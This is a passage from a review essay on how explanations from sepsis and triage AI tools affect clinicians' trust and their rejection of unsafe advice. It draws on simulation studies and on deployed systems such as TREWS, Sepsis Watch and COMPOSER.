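In a written case, the clinician usually has much the same information as the tool, whereas on a ward she has more and can gather more still. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether the blood pressure responded, or by using ultrasound. One said this would give them better data than the algorithm had. Clinicians who can't examine the patient may rely on the tool more than they would at the bedside. They also can't use an explanation as the Toronto clinicians described, to decide what to examine.

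Doctors also adjust treatment over time. A doctor who is unsure whether a septic patient needs more fluid can give some and check the blood pressure an hour or two later. Several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky dose for the four hours covered by each AI Clinician recommendation. Participants in the experiments made only one decision per patient, so those who agreed with the advice but wanted to wait looked much like those who disagreed.

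The participants also decided alone, although staff in Toronto and Pittsburgh wanted explanations partly to convince other people. A list of contributing factors might not help a doctor decide but still help a nurse persuade that doctor to come. The null results from Vienna and from the dosing study are evidence against the idea that explanations change the reader's own judgement, but neither study tested whether they help persuade other people.

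Participants also never learned whether the advice had been right, although clinicians in Toronto and Australia based their trust largely on a tool's record. Doctors might care more about a tool's reasons after seeing it fail twice in a week, or less after seeing it succeed fifty times. The cases included no stream of false alerts. The researchers chose which patients came with advice, and participants had set time aside to consider it. Sivaraman and colleagues picked only patients for whom the AI disagreed with usual practice, so their clinicians saw far more disagreement than they would with a typical tool.

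The realism of the time pressure is harder to judge. The Vienna doctors spent about three minutes on each patient, close to what a triage nurse has, and the researchers meant the workload to be tiring. But the doctors finished with about an hour to spare, and nobody interrupted them. They also had no patients waiting to be seen, who are part of the pressure in an emergency department.

The participants were also mostly doctors, and those in the experiments with doses and survival estimates worked in intensive care. None of those experiments included a triage nurse ranking newly arrived patients. Doctors in the Vienna study used full charts to decide who should get an ICU bed, although the study calls this task triage.

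Finally, a written answer doesn't show whether the participant looked at the explanation. The doctors in the dosing study may have read the five variables and dismissed them, or may have gone straight to the recommended dose. Researchers would need to track their eyes to know which they did.

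## Experiments at a simulated bedside

Researchers at Imperial College London had intensive care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis in a mock ICU. Unlike in a written case, the doctors could examine the patient and talk to a nurse. The glasses recorded whether they looked at the explanations.

Two papers report the results. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers what the doctors looked at, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers what they decided. The eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, and these 19 are evidently the participants in the 2024 paper. The papers therefore describe one experiment, and neither is a replication of the other. Most of the researchers had also worked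 on the dosing experiment with 86 doctors.

### Six patients and an invented adviser

The doctor entered a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The screen then showed the doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, along with four explanations, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This question distinguishes doctors who thought the advice was dangerous from those who would merely have chosen different doses.

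Each doctor saw six patients. The AI gave safe advice for four and unsafe advice for two, meaning an extreme over- or underdose of one or both drugs. In one unsafe case, it recommended much more noradrenaline for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the tool.

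The researchers invented the advice. They told the doctors that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. In a pilot of the cases with other doctors, 93% of the ratings agreed with the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe.

One explanation described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the tool's predicted change in the risk of death. The screen also listed the five most important measurements and the three past cases that had supposedly influenced the tool most.

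### How often doctors stopped unsafe advice

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes cases in which doctors did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior doctor would usually have rejected it. But the 92% is not comparable with the 29%, which counts only recommendations that doctors stopped themselves. Doctors did not stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for a senior opinion either.

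The 29% is also high for advice that the researchers considered safe. Doctors disagree widely about these doses. Before seeing any advice, the 19 doctors with eye-tracking data prescribed fluid rates that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A safe dose could therefore look wrong to a doctor who would have given much less.

An explanation helps if it widens the gap between these two percentages. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation. The table compares the results with those for two invented explanations.

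| | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | Unsafe doses let through | Safe doses stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the simulation | 83% | 29% | 17 | 261 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 70% | 15% | 30 | 135 |
| Explanation that exposes bad advice | 90% | 20% | 10 | 180 |

Both explanations would lead doctors to accept more of the tool's advice, but the one that makes all advice more convincing would nearly double the number of unsafe doses that reach patients.

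Accepting unsafe advice can do more harm than rejecting safe advice. A doctor who rejects safe advice gives the dose she would have given anyway, so the patient gets ordinary care, but a doctor who accepts an unsafe dose may harm a patient she would have treated properly without the tool. Nagendran and colleagues similarly call excessive reluctance to use AI less dangerous than excessive reliance on it. An explanation should therefore be judged mainly by whether it helps clinicians reject bad advice.

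The London experiment did not test what difference the explanations made, because every doctor saw them. The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, and might have stopped more or fewer without explanations. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a design with six arms, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

### Influence that remains after rejection

Doctors changed their prescriptions after 46% of the recommendations. The weight they gave to the AI's advice, measured as in the Vienna experiment, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. This weight is the fraction of the distance that a doctor moves from the planned dose to the advised dose, so the same weight changes a dose much more when the advice is extreme. With a weight of one fifth, a doctor who planned to give 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute would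 give 0.11 if the advice were 0.15, and 0.18 if it were 0.50.

Doctors changed their noradrenaline doses by 0.01 on average after safe advice and by 0.08 after unsafe advice, but they changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour, against 80 after safe advice). A doctor can therefore reject the AI's dose as dangerous and still give more of a powerful drug than she had planned. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so the shift was partly a sign of doubt.

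Unsafe advice made doctors more likely to ask for a senior opinion. They did so in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped unsafe advice about as often as their seniors (79% against 83%) but asked for help far more often (70% against 28%). A junior doctor working at night with no senior colleague nearby might not stop it as often.

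The researchers also tested whether a colleague could change the doctor's mind. In one of the two unsafe cases, after the doctor had decided whether to stop the AI's doses, the nurse argued against the decision up to three times, following a script that covered the law and the technology's benefits and limits. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, let through an unsafe dose that they had first stopped. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%. A real nurse who knew both the patient and the doctor might also be more persuasive than a researcher with a script.

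Nurses in Pittsburgh had wanted explanations partly to help them persuade doctors. Such explanations would be useful when the tool is right, but in the simulation the nurse was arguing for a dangerous dose, so an explanation that strengthened the nurse's case would have done harm.

Colleagues can also use a machine's information to correct each other. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) watched 45 teams of four ICU doctors and nurses treat a mannequin with a life-threatening condition, using a ventilator that adjusts itself. In the better-performing teams, staff who had just looked up information on the ventilator were more likely than expected to propose a new diagnosis or contradict a colleague. Those who had just asked another team member were less likely to do so. The ventilator mainly displayed measurements, though, and the study did not test explanations or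 bad advice.

### What the doctors looked at

The eye-tracking glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Fixations on the AI screen averaged 962 with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the doctors looked longer at the recommendation itself and did not turn to the explanations for help.

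However, the data are compatible with both no extra attention to the explanations and a good deal of it. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. The researchers calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference in gaze on the explanations. Six of the 19 (32%) were senior doctors, compared with 55% of the full group.

However, the doctors did look at the explanations, which were shown on a large screen. They looked at them three to six times as much as chance would predict, given how much of their view the explanations filled. On the same measure, the figure was 1.6 times for the paper chart and 12.5 times for the vital signs monitor. The written-case experiment on doses had left open whether doctors skipped the explanations.

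Across the four explanations, the researchers found no correlation between a doctor's fixations on an explanation and how useful she rated it. Doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 but the past cases at only 1.4, although they looked at the past cases the most relative to their size. They looked at the list of important measurements the least. Three case descriptions take longer to read than a chart, so a long look may only mean that there was a lot of text.

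People usually blink less when they concentrate. The doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI displays and 12 times while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. They may have been concentrating less on the AI, though the small print of a paper chart could also explain some of the difference.

After unsafe advice, the doctors did not look more at the monitor or the chart either, so they seem not to have gone back to the patient's data to find out why the advice was so odd. Such return visits are among the most useful things eye tracking can reveal. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, tests whether readers return to the image when the AI's output deserves a second look. It uses gaze to supplement measures of what people decide.

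### From looking to rejecting

An explanation can prevent a bad dose only if the doctor looks at it, understands it, notices that it is faulty or gives no good reason for the dose, and rejects the dose on those grounds. Eye tracking measures only the first of these steps. A doctor may look at a chart for 20 seconds because it confuses her, or see in two seconds that it makes no sense. She may also have already rejected the dose and be reading the explanation out of curiosity.

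People may also not notice when an explanation is poor. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which people without medical training followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, whether good or bad. Participants may have taken the explanation itself as a sign that the advice was sound. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor.

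The explanations in the London experiment could hardly have helped doctors spot unsafe advice, because they were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case. If the same five measurements appear next to a sensible noradrenaline dose and a dangerous one, a doctor cannot tell from the list whether the recommended dose is safe. At most, she might notice that nothing on the screen justified an extreme dose. The researchers kept the explanations the same to avoid adding more arms to a small study, and they list this as a limitation.

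The doctors probably didn't need the explanations. Each had just written down her own doses, so an extreme recommendation stood out. That would also explain why they did not go back to the chart. Clinicians have no such help in spotting a false sepsis alert, since a score of 62 looks the same whether or not the patient will develop sepsis. The 83% rejection rate therefore probably overstates how often clinicians would reject wrong predictions from risk tools, and the researchers warn that their unsafe cases were deliberately extreme.

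Clinicians respond differently to less obvious errors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for complicated written sepsis cases in which the AI's advice was often poor. Those who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice, as judged by five sepsis experts, in 56% of decisions, compared with 32% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the advice was poor, they often picked a treatment one step away from it, which was far more likely to be right than one further off.

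They did this without an explanation of the model. But unaided physicians chose the best treatment in 47% of decisions, and the difference from 56% was not statistically significant. The physicians also chose the AI's exact recommendation more often than they would have unaided, and the increase was about the same for good and bad advice.

### Wrong advice in an emergency

The London doctors had no deadline and no other patients waiting. The online trauma simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues used a video instead of a mannequin, so it was less physically realistic, but it gave emergency, surgical and critical care staff a countdown clock. A recording described an injured child for about 90 seconds, and participants then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed blood or brain surgery. When the display included recommendations, they appeared at the end of the recording,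 and a quarter of them were deliberately wrong.

In about a third of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so any explanation attached to it would also have come too late. An earlier recommendation would reach more people, but it would rest on less information and would probably be wrong more often.

Participants who had already decided seldom changed their minds. Of the 31 answers that were already correct when a wrong recommendation appeared, participants changed only two to match it. Of the 66 that were already wrong when a correct recommendation appeared, they corrected 15. Twelve decisions were still open when wrong advice appeared, and half of these ended up wrong. Committing to an answer first seems to protect clinicians from bad advice, but also to limit how much they benefit from good advice. One surgical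 resident said that in real life, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says".

Counting how often a final answer matches wrong advice exaggerates the harm, because clinicians can make the same mistake independently. In the trauma simulation, 34 final answers matched a wrong recommendation that had appeared, but participants had chosen 26 of them beforehand. Researchers therefore need comparison cases in which clinicians do not see the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians diagnosed randomly chosen cases with the AI's help and others without it. The researchers expected diagnoses to match wrong suggestions more often when physicians could see them. The London researchers took a similar precaution with doses by recording each doctor's prescription before showing the advice.

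More text may be a burden in an emergency, even for experts. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) had 12 specialists in childhood diabetes each lead a team through a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The specialists could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, which they rated +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability on a scale from −3 to +3. They had to sift through and check its wordy suggestions when they had the least attention to spare. Monzani and colleagues recommend tools that explain their reasoning, but they did not test whether the specialists would have had time to read the explanations.

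## Interviews and records from systems in use

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke University interviewed clinicians who had worked with two sepsis warning systems for months, seen them fail and heard colleagues complain about them. Simulations end before clinicians get this kind of experience. The Johns Hopkins system marks the measurements that counted most towards an alert, while the Duke system does not explain its scores.

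### An alert with stars

Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, in the ED of a 285-bed community hospital in November 2017 and extended it to the wards and the ICU from March 2018. When TREWS flags a patient for possible sepsis, an icon appears in the doctor's patient list. There is no pop-up, and the doctor does not have to respond. A doctor who clicks the icon can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until she knows more.

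The page behind the icon also contains the explanation. It lists the measurements that went into the model, with their values, and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces one value at a time with the average for all patients and records how much the predicted risk changes. For example, an invented patient of 30 has a risk of 40%:

| Value replaced by the average | New risk | Size of change |
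|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 24% | 16 points |
| Age | 52% | 12 points |
| Breathing rate | 31% | 9 points |
| Pulse | 39% | 1 point |

If the software starred two values, they would be lactate and age. The patient's youth lowers the risk, but a star doesn't show whether a value counts for or against sepsis. Like other methods that change one input at a time, this one can also fail to star either of two tests that carry the same information.

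Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at the hospital who had all used TREWS for at least six months. Fifteen of the 20 worked in the ED or the ICU. Most could not say how TREWS worked differently from the simple rule-based alert it had replaced. Some believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the old alert did.

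Not knowing the logic behind individual TREWS alerts did not bother the clinicians much. Some were curious, but they did not think that knowing it would change their decisions. One physician said it was "more than enough" to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining". The clinicians also had little time to explore the more advanced features, such as feature importance.

In Toronto, all ten clinicians had considered it essential to know what drove a prediction. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Henry and colleagues asked about the model's calculations, while most of the Toronto clinicians wanted to know its variables. TREWS users already had the variables and their values on the page. They may not have thought to ask for information they already had, and the researchers did not test whether they would miss it if it were removed.

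When the clinicians said that the logic would not change their decisions, they were also predicting their own behaviour. In the written-case experiments, clinicians were poor judges of how explanations affected them. The interviewed clinicians may also have been wrong, in either direction, perhaps by overlooking the effect of a star they had glanced at for a second.

### Where the trust came from

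All 20 clinicians thought TREWS was better than the alert it replaced. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. Part of the clinicians' goodwill toward TREWS may therefore have come from the comparison, and clinicians at a hospital that already had a good alert might have liked TREWS less.

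Clinicians also gave more specific reasons for trusting the tool. They had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. They valued published studies, and an ED physician wanted to know whether the people in the validation study looked "like the patients that I'm treating". The developers came to staff meetings, answered questions and let departments adjust the display and the alert's sensitivity. One clinician wanted to understand why the developers had built the tool, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators".

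Some of these sources of trust are better evidence than others. A department head's recommendation may reflect enthusiasm for a system as much as the system's accuracy. A doctor's own experience is a better guide if she finds out what happened to her patients, but many ED patients leave for a ward before she can.

The timing of the alerts probably mattered as much as any of these. Clinicians had told the developers early on that they wanted to check alerts at the bedside, so TREWS alerted them only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Every alert therefore came with an abnormal finding, such as falling blood pressure, that the doctor could confirm. The finding served as a kind of explanation because it gave the doctor a medical reason to act, although it did not show how the model had reached its score.

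Staff may not be as indifferent to the model's logic when a tool warns earlier. When the interviewers asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis. They did not ask for a better explanation of the model. The drawback of learning from a dismissed alert is that a patient has to be treated late first.

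Some clinicians did not think more trust would be an improvement. One expected many colleagues to "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do" and stop assessing patients. Several worried that regulators would use such systems to standardise care, so that a doctor who disagreed with an alert might still have to treat the patient.

The interviews cover clinicians at one hospital who agreed to take part. The interviewers knew the system, and some of the researchers had built it. Suchi Saria, the senior author, founded and owns shares in Bayesian Health, which licenses technology from Johns Hopkins. She, the first author Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to revenue under the licence.

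### What doctors did with 31,591 alerts

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, analysed records of how doctors used TREWS at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 visits and raised an alert in 31,591 of them, or about 7%. Doctors and other prescribers entered an evaluation for 89% of all alerts, and did so within three hours for 73% of all alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

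The 89% adoption rate is unusually high. According to the researchers, clinicians typically respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from such systems unless the hospital hires staff to deal with them. But Henry and colleagues counted an alert as adopted if a doctor recorded any verdict on it, so a doctor who dismissed every alert within minutes would have a perfect adoption record. The rate therefore doesn't show how many alerts doctors trusted. The researchers separate evaluating the patient, judging the alert correct, and treating, and only the last two give any evidence of whether the doctor followed the tool.

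The published counts allow a rough check on whether doctors accepted the right alerts. The researchers later reviewed the records and used fixed criteria to identify patients with sepsis. Subtracting these patients from the totals leaves those who did not meet the criteria.

| | Sepsis by the criteria | No sepsis by the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts evaluated | about 7,600 | about 20,600 |
| Alerts confirmed | about 5,400 | about 5,300 |
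| Share confirmed | 71% | about 25% |

Doctors were almost three times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one, as they should be if their reliance is calibrated. But the comparison overstates how well they told the two apart, because the criteria count orders that indicate a suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert will usually order such tests and treatments, which then help the patient meet the criteria. The figures also don't show whether doctors based their judgement on the stars, the organ dysfunction, their own examination, or all three.

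When a doctor confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order for patients with sepsis was 1.85 hours shorter than when the doctor dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. The researchers left out patients who already had an order for antibiotics and adjusted for how ill the patients were. Even so, a doctor who confirms an alert believes the patient has sepsis and might have ordered antibiotics soon without it. Holding alerts back until signs appeared does not seem to have made TREWS useless as a warning, but these figures don't establish how much time it saved.

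Among patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, doctors dismissed 712 of the 2,463 correct alerts they evaluated in time (29%). They were more likely to do so when the patient was younger, lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in general. A warning could help most when typical symptoms are absent, but apparently neither the stars nor the tool's reputation was enough to persuade doctors in these cases.

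### Emergency staff, night shifts and earlier alerts

After adjustment for the patient and the time of day, ED staff were 1.22 times as likely as staff elsewhere to evaluate an alert within three hours. The TREWS study offers several reasons. ED doctors know less about each patient, follow a sepsis protocol that Medicare measures, and look at the record more often. They also see more alerts, because most patients trigger their first one in the ED.

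Any of these reasons could apply even if ED staff did not find the explanation more convincing. The comparison also provides little evidence about intensive care, because there were too few alerts outside the ED for the researchers to analyze the other units separately.

Doctors who had recently evaluated another alert were also 1.22 times as likely to respond. This fits the claim that trust grows with use, but people who like a tool also use it more, so it is unclear which came first. Doctors were less likely to respond when the unit had had many alerts over the previous day, which seems to reflect fatigue.

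The records also cast some doubt on clinicians' predictions of how they will use these tools. When Schwartz and colleagues interviewed clinicians about CONCERN, the deterioration tool that colours patients green, yellow or red, many expected to rely on such tools more at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well. In the TREWS records, doctors dismissed true alerts more often in the evening and at night than in the morning. The tools and hospitals differ, and tired doctors may have dismissed alerts because it was quicker than filling in the rest of the page. But filling in the page is part of using the tool, and the clinicians who expected to rely on such tools more at night may not have considered that work.

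### Sepsis Watch: a nurse on the telephone

Duke University Hospital launched Sepsis Watch in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. Every hour, a neural network estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours, but it shows no reasons for its estimate. A tablet displays each patient as a coloured card, which is yellow, orange or red for rising risk and black if the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.

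A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, watches the tablet from elsewhere in the building. The ED doctors do not see it. When a red or black card appears, the nurse reads the patient's record and calls the senior doctor in the ED. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the tests and treatments happen on time.

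Sendak (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, reports that clinical leaders chose to give up interpretability because they cared most about positive predictive value. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that treatment is largely the same for all of them. This is a good argument for not explaining what to do after a correct alert, but a weaker one for leaving out explanations that help a doctor judge whether the alert is correct. A doctor might still want to know, for example, that the model was reacting to a chronic lung disease and not an infection.

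The Duke team focused on relationships instead. Doctors and nurses who had helped design the system promoted it to their colleagues, while the statisticians who had built the model had little contact with frontline staff in the four weeks before launch. Nurses trained on a test version with invented patients. Weekly reports showed the number of patients and whether they got the recommended treatment on time. The planned measures did not include the share of alerts that were correct. The team also avoided the term "artificial intelligence" in every presentation, although the Johns Hopkins physician had thought clinicians needed to know only that it was machine learning.

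*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews from January to April 2019 with eight of the nurses and seven ED physicians. The nurses praised the system's accuracy, but the physicians trusted it less and said it missed important cases and raised false alarms.

The two groups had seen different evidence. One nurse trusted the system because patients it had flagged in the ED later arrived in her unit, seriously ill. An ED physician distrusted it because at least two of his patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. Both reasoned sensibly from the cases they saw, but neither saw enough to judge the system. The nurse heard little about flagged patients who turned out to be well. The physician could not tell whether the model had missed his two patients or a nurse had seen the card and waited, as some nurses did until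 the record contained more information.

The nurses had also received more training and more reports of the programme's success than the physicians. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop it, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses liked their new role, whereas each call interrupted the physicians. The hospital's different treatment of the two groups therefore probably explains some of the difference in trust.

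A survey of another sepsis warning system in use found a similar gap. The 2026 review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that 180 nurses and 107 doctors and other prescribers assessed 362 alerts. Thirty per cent of the nurses but only 9% of the prescribers said that an alert had changed the patient's care. Nurses may gain more from an alert because it gives them a reason to call someone, as the nurses in Pittsburgh had hoped.

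### Explaining a score that nobody can explain

When a patient looked well, ED physicians at Duke asked the nurse on the telephone why Sepsis Watch had rated him as high-risk. She could see only the colour of the card. One nurse said of such questions, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way".

Nurses coped by building a case from the patient's record. One described opening the call with the patient's complaint and the tests already done, to show that it was not "a cold call". This gave the physician something to agree or disagree with, and may have been more useful to him than a chart of contributions. But the reasons were the nurse's own, so her account could still have sounded convincing if the model had flagged the patient because of an error in the data, like the reasons GPT-4 wrote for another model's predictions.

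Physicians who were given no explanation came up with their own. One was sure that the model gave great weight to blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. Whenever he ordered one, he said, "sixty minutes later I'll get a phone call". He thought the calls showed only that he had been thinking about infection.

His theory was plausible because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, such as lactate and antibiotics. The developers included them because they improved the model's performance. The model also updates its scores every hour, which would fit the delay he noticed. But patients who need blood cultures also tend to have a fever and a fast pulse, and the model may have been responding to those. The developers could have tested the theory by removing the blood culture order from a few patients' data and running the model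 again, which is far easier than explaining the whole prediction.

An alert that follows the doctor's own suspicion gives her no new information. Something like this seems to have happened with the Epic sepsis model. According to the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. TREWS does not use antibiotics as an input, which removes one way for a model's predictions to reflect what the doctor already suspects.

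The physicians wanted feedback about patients whose sepsis they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. Sendak likewise found that frontline staff cared most about individual cases, while hospital leaders were more interested in statistics. The team began to prepare reports on individual patients for the staff who had treated them.

Such feedback would probably increase trust without calibrating it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the doctor received 50 alerts for patients she did not suspect of having sepsis, and six of these were correct. If the hospital tells her only about those six, she will remember the tool as right every time she disagreed with it. She would need to hear about all 50 to learn that such alerts are correct about one time in eight, and she would also need to hear about the four patients with sepsis whom the tool never flagged.

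Some physicians relied on the system without trusting it. They said that even when they did not believe an alert, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. One said that he was "just waiting for their call", which kept sepsis on his mind. Others paid attention in the early weeks because they feared that they could be sued if they did not treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. A record of how often physicians followed the alerts would not have distinguished trust from vigilance or fear.

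The early reports from Duke do not show whether any of this helped patients. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025) credits Sepsis Watch with improved treatment and cites 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, but that figure is from Sendak's baseline, before the launch.

### Reasons that staff may never open

CONCERN comes with more explanation than TREWS or Sepsis Watch. When a clinician clicks on the coloured circle, a screen shows five groups of inputs, how much each group contributed to the prediction, the nursing notes behind them and how the patient's risk has changed during the stay. The screen covers much of what clinicians asked for before such tools existed.

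Some of the people Schwartz and colleagues interviewed did not seem to know that CONCERN could show what went into its score. A nurse said she would look for the information that made the algorithm classify a patient as unstable, and a physician thought there was "a way to review" what had gone into the score. Another nurse said she did not really know how it was calculated. The hospitals had introduced CONCERN during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little opportunity for in-person training. Others knew enough about the tool and did not want more detail, because they treated the colour it displayed as one item among many.

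These users had less experience than the TREWS users and were more inclined to say that understanding mattered. When asked how they would decide whether CONCERN was accurate, some said they would want to understand it better. They may eventually have come to rely on experience instead, as the Australian researchers suggested. But the studies covered different tools, and nobody interviewed the same clinicians in their first month and again a year later.

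When a nurse in either of two San Diego emergency departments opens the record of a patient whom the COMPOSER model rates as high-risk, a window automatically shows the model's top reasons. The nurse can answer that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way or that she will notify a doctor immediately. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues found in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) that nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without an answer during the first five months. They answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor.

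A window that prompts for an answer gets a high response rate more easily than an icon that does not. The answers also silenced the alert, for eight hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected" and for 12 if the nurse promised to notify a doctor. Nurses who wanted fewer alerts therefore had a reason to choose the second answer even if they did not plan to call. Patients whose nurse promised to notify a doctor did get antibiotics sooner, which is some evidence that nurses meant their answers, but these patients may also have looked more ill.

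COMPOSER had other advantages that could explain its reception. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month, so alert fatigue was unlikely. The model also does not score patients who are too unlike those in its training data, which had reduced false alarms by 75% in earlier tests. This resembles the Toronto clinicians' request for alerts only when the model was very certain.

Boussina and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of sepsis patients died after the launch, when 11.4% would have died without the tool. They projected earlier trends forward because both emergency departments began using the tool on the same day, leaving no comparison group. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. All the nurses saw the reasons for the alerts, so the study could not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the alerts, the training or the extra attention to sepsis.

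### When the alerts are poor

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes the contrast with TREWS largely to clinicians having helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems differ in their data, their setting and what they predict.

Poor alerts may be reason enough for clinicians to stop reading them. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version of the model in two county EDs, where only 7.6% of alerts were correct. In half of the sepsis patients whom the model flagged, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and no explanation could fix that delay. An accurate list of reasons might help a doctor recognise a correct alert, but she would have to read about 12 incorrect alerts for each correct one, so it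 would be understandable if she stopped.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes interviews and questionnaires with 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres. They reported more distrust, confusion and difficulty with interpretation for machine-learning tools than for rule-based ones, whereas the 20 TREWS users at Johns Hopkins had preferred the machine-learning tool. The difference may arise because the leaders were describing a range of systems, presumably including some that had gone badly, while researchers are more likely to interview users of a tool that has stayed in use for six months.

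Frontline staff have also named opacity as a reason for distrust. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of health professionals' views, lists it with false alarms, low precision and doubts about whether the alerts find critically ill patients. Most of the other reasons concern the tool's accuracy.

Alerts can also improve care by prompting staff who need no explanation. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a randomised trial with 598 ED patients, in which a sepsis flag in the electronic record also sent an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at a Thai hospital, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% without the alert. Both trials show that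 alerts can change what staff do, but they measured the speed of treatment, not trust. They also only compared having an alert with not having one, so neither tested different explanations.

There is even less evidence from daily use for triage tools. The Shanghai survey by Jiang and colleagues recorded only opinions, but it found that among nurses who saw more clinical or legal risk in the tool, a favourable attitude was slightly less closely linked to an intention to use it.

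### Why daily use cannot isolate the explanation

None of these studies of live systems gave explanations to some clinicians and withheld them from others, or recorded who looked at them. TREWS used stars to explain its alerts and Sepsis Watch alerts came without reasons, but comparing the two would not show what effect the explanations had, because the systems differed in other ways. TREWS alerts went directly to the doctor after a visible sign had appeared, while Sepsis Watch alerts reached the doctor by telephone, sometimes about a patient who looked well. The hospitals, models and training also differed.

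A better explanation might still have helped TREWS users, even though the tool succeeded with a poor one, which showed stars without directions or sizes. They might have used a better display to reconsider some of the 712 true alerts that they dismissed, or they might have ignored it too. A more persuasive display might also have led them to confirm more than a quarter of the false alerts.

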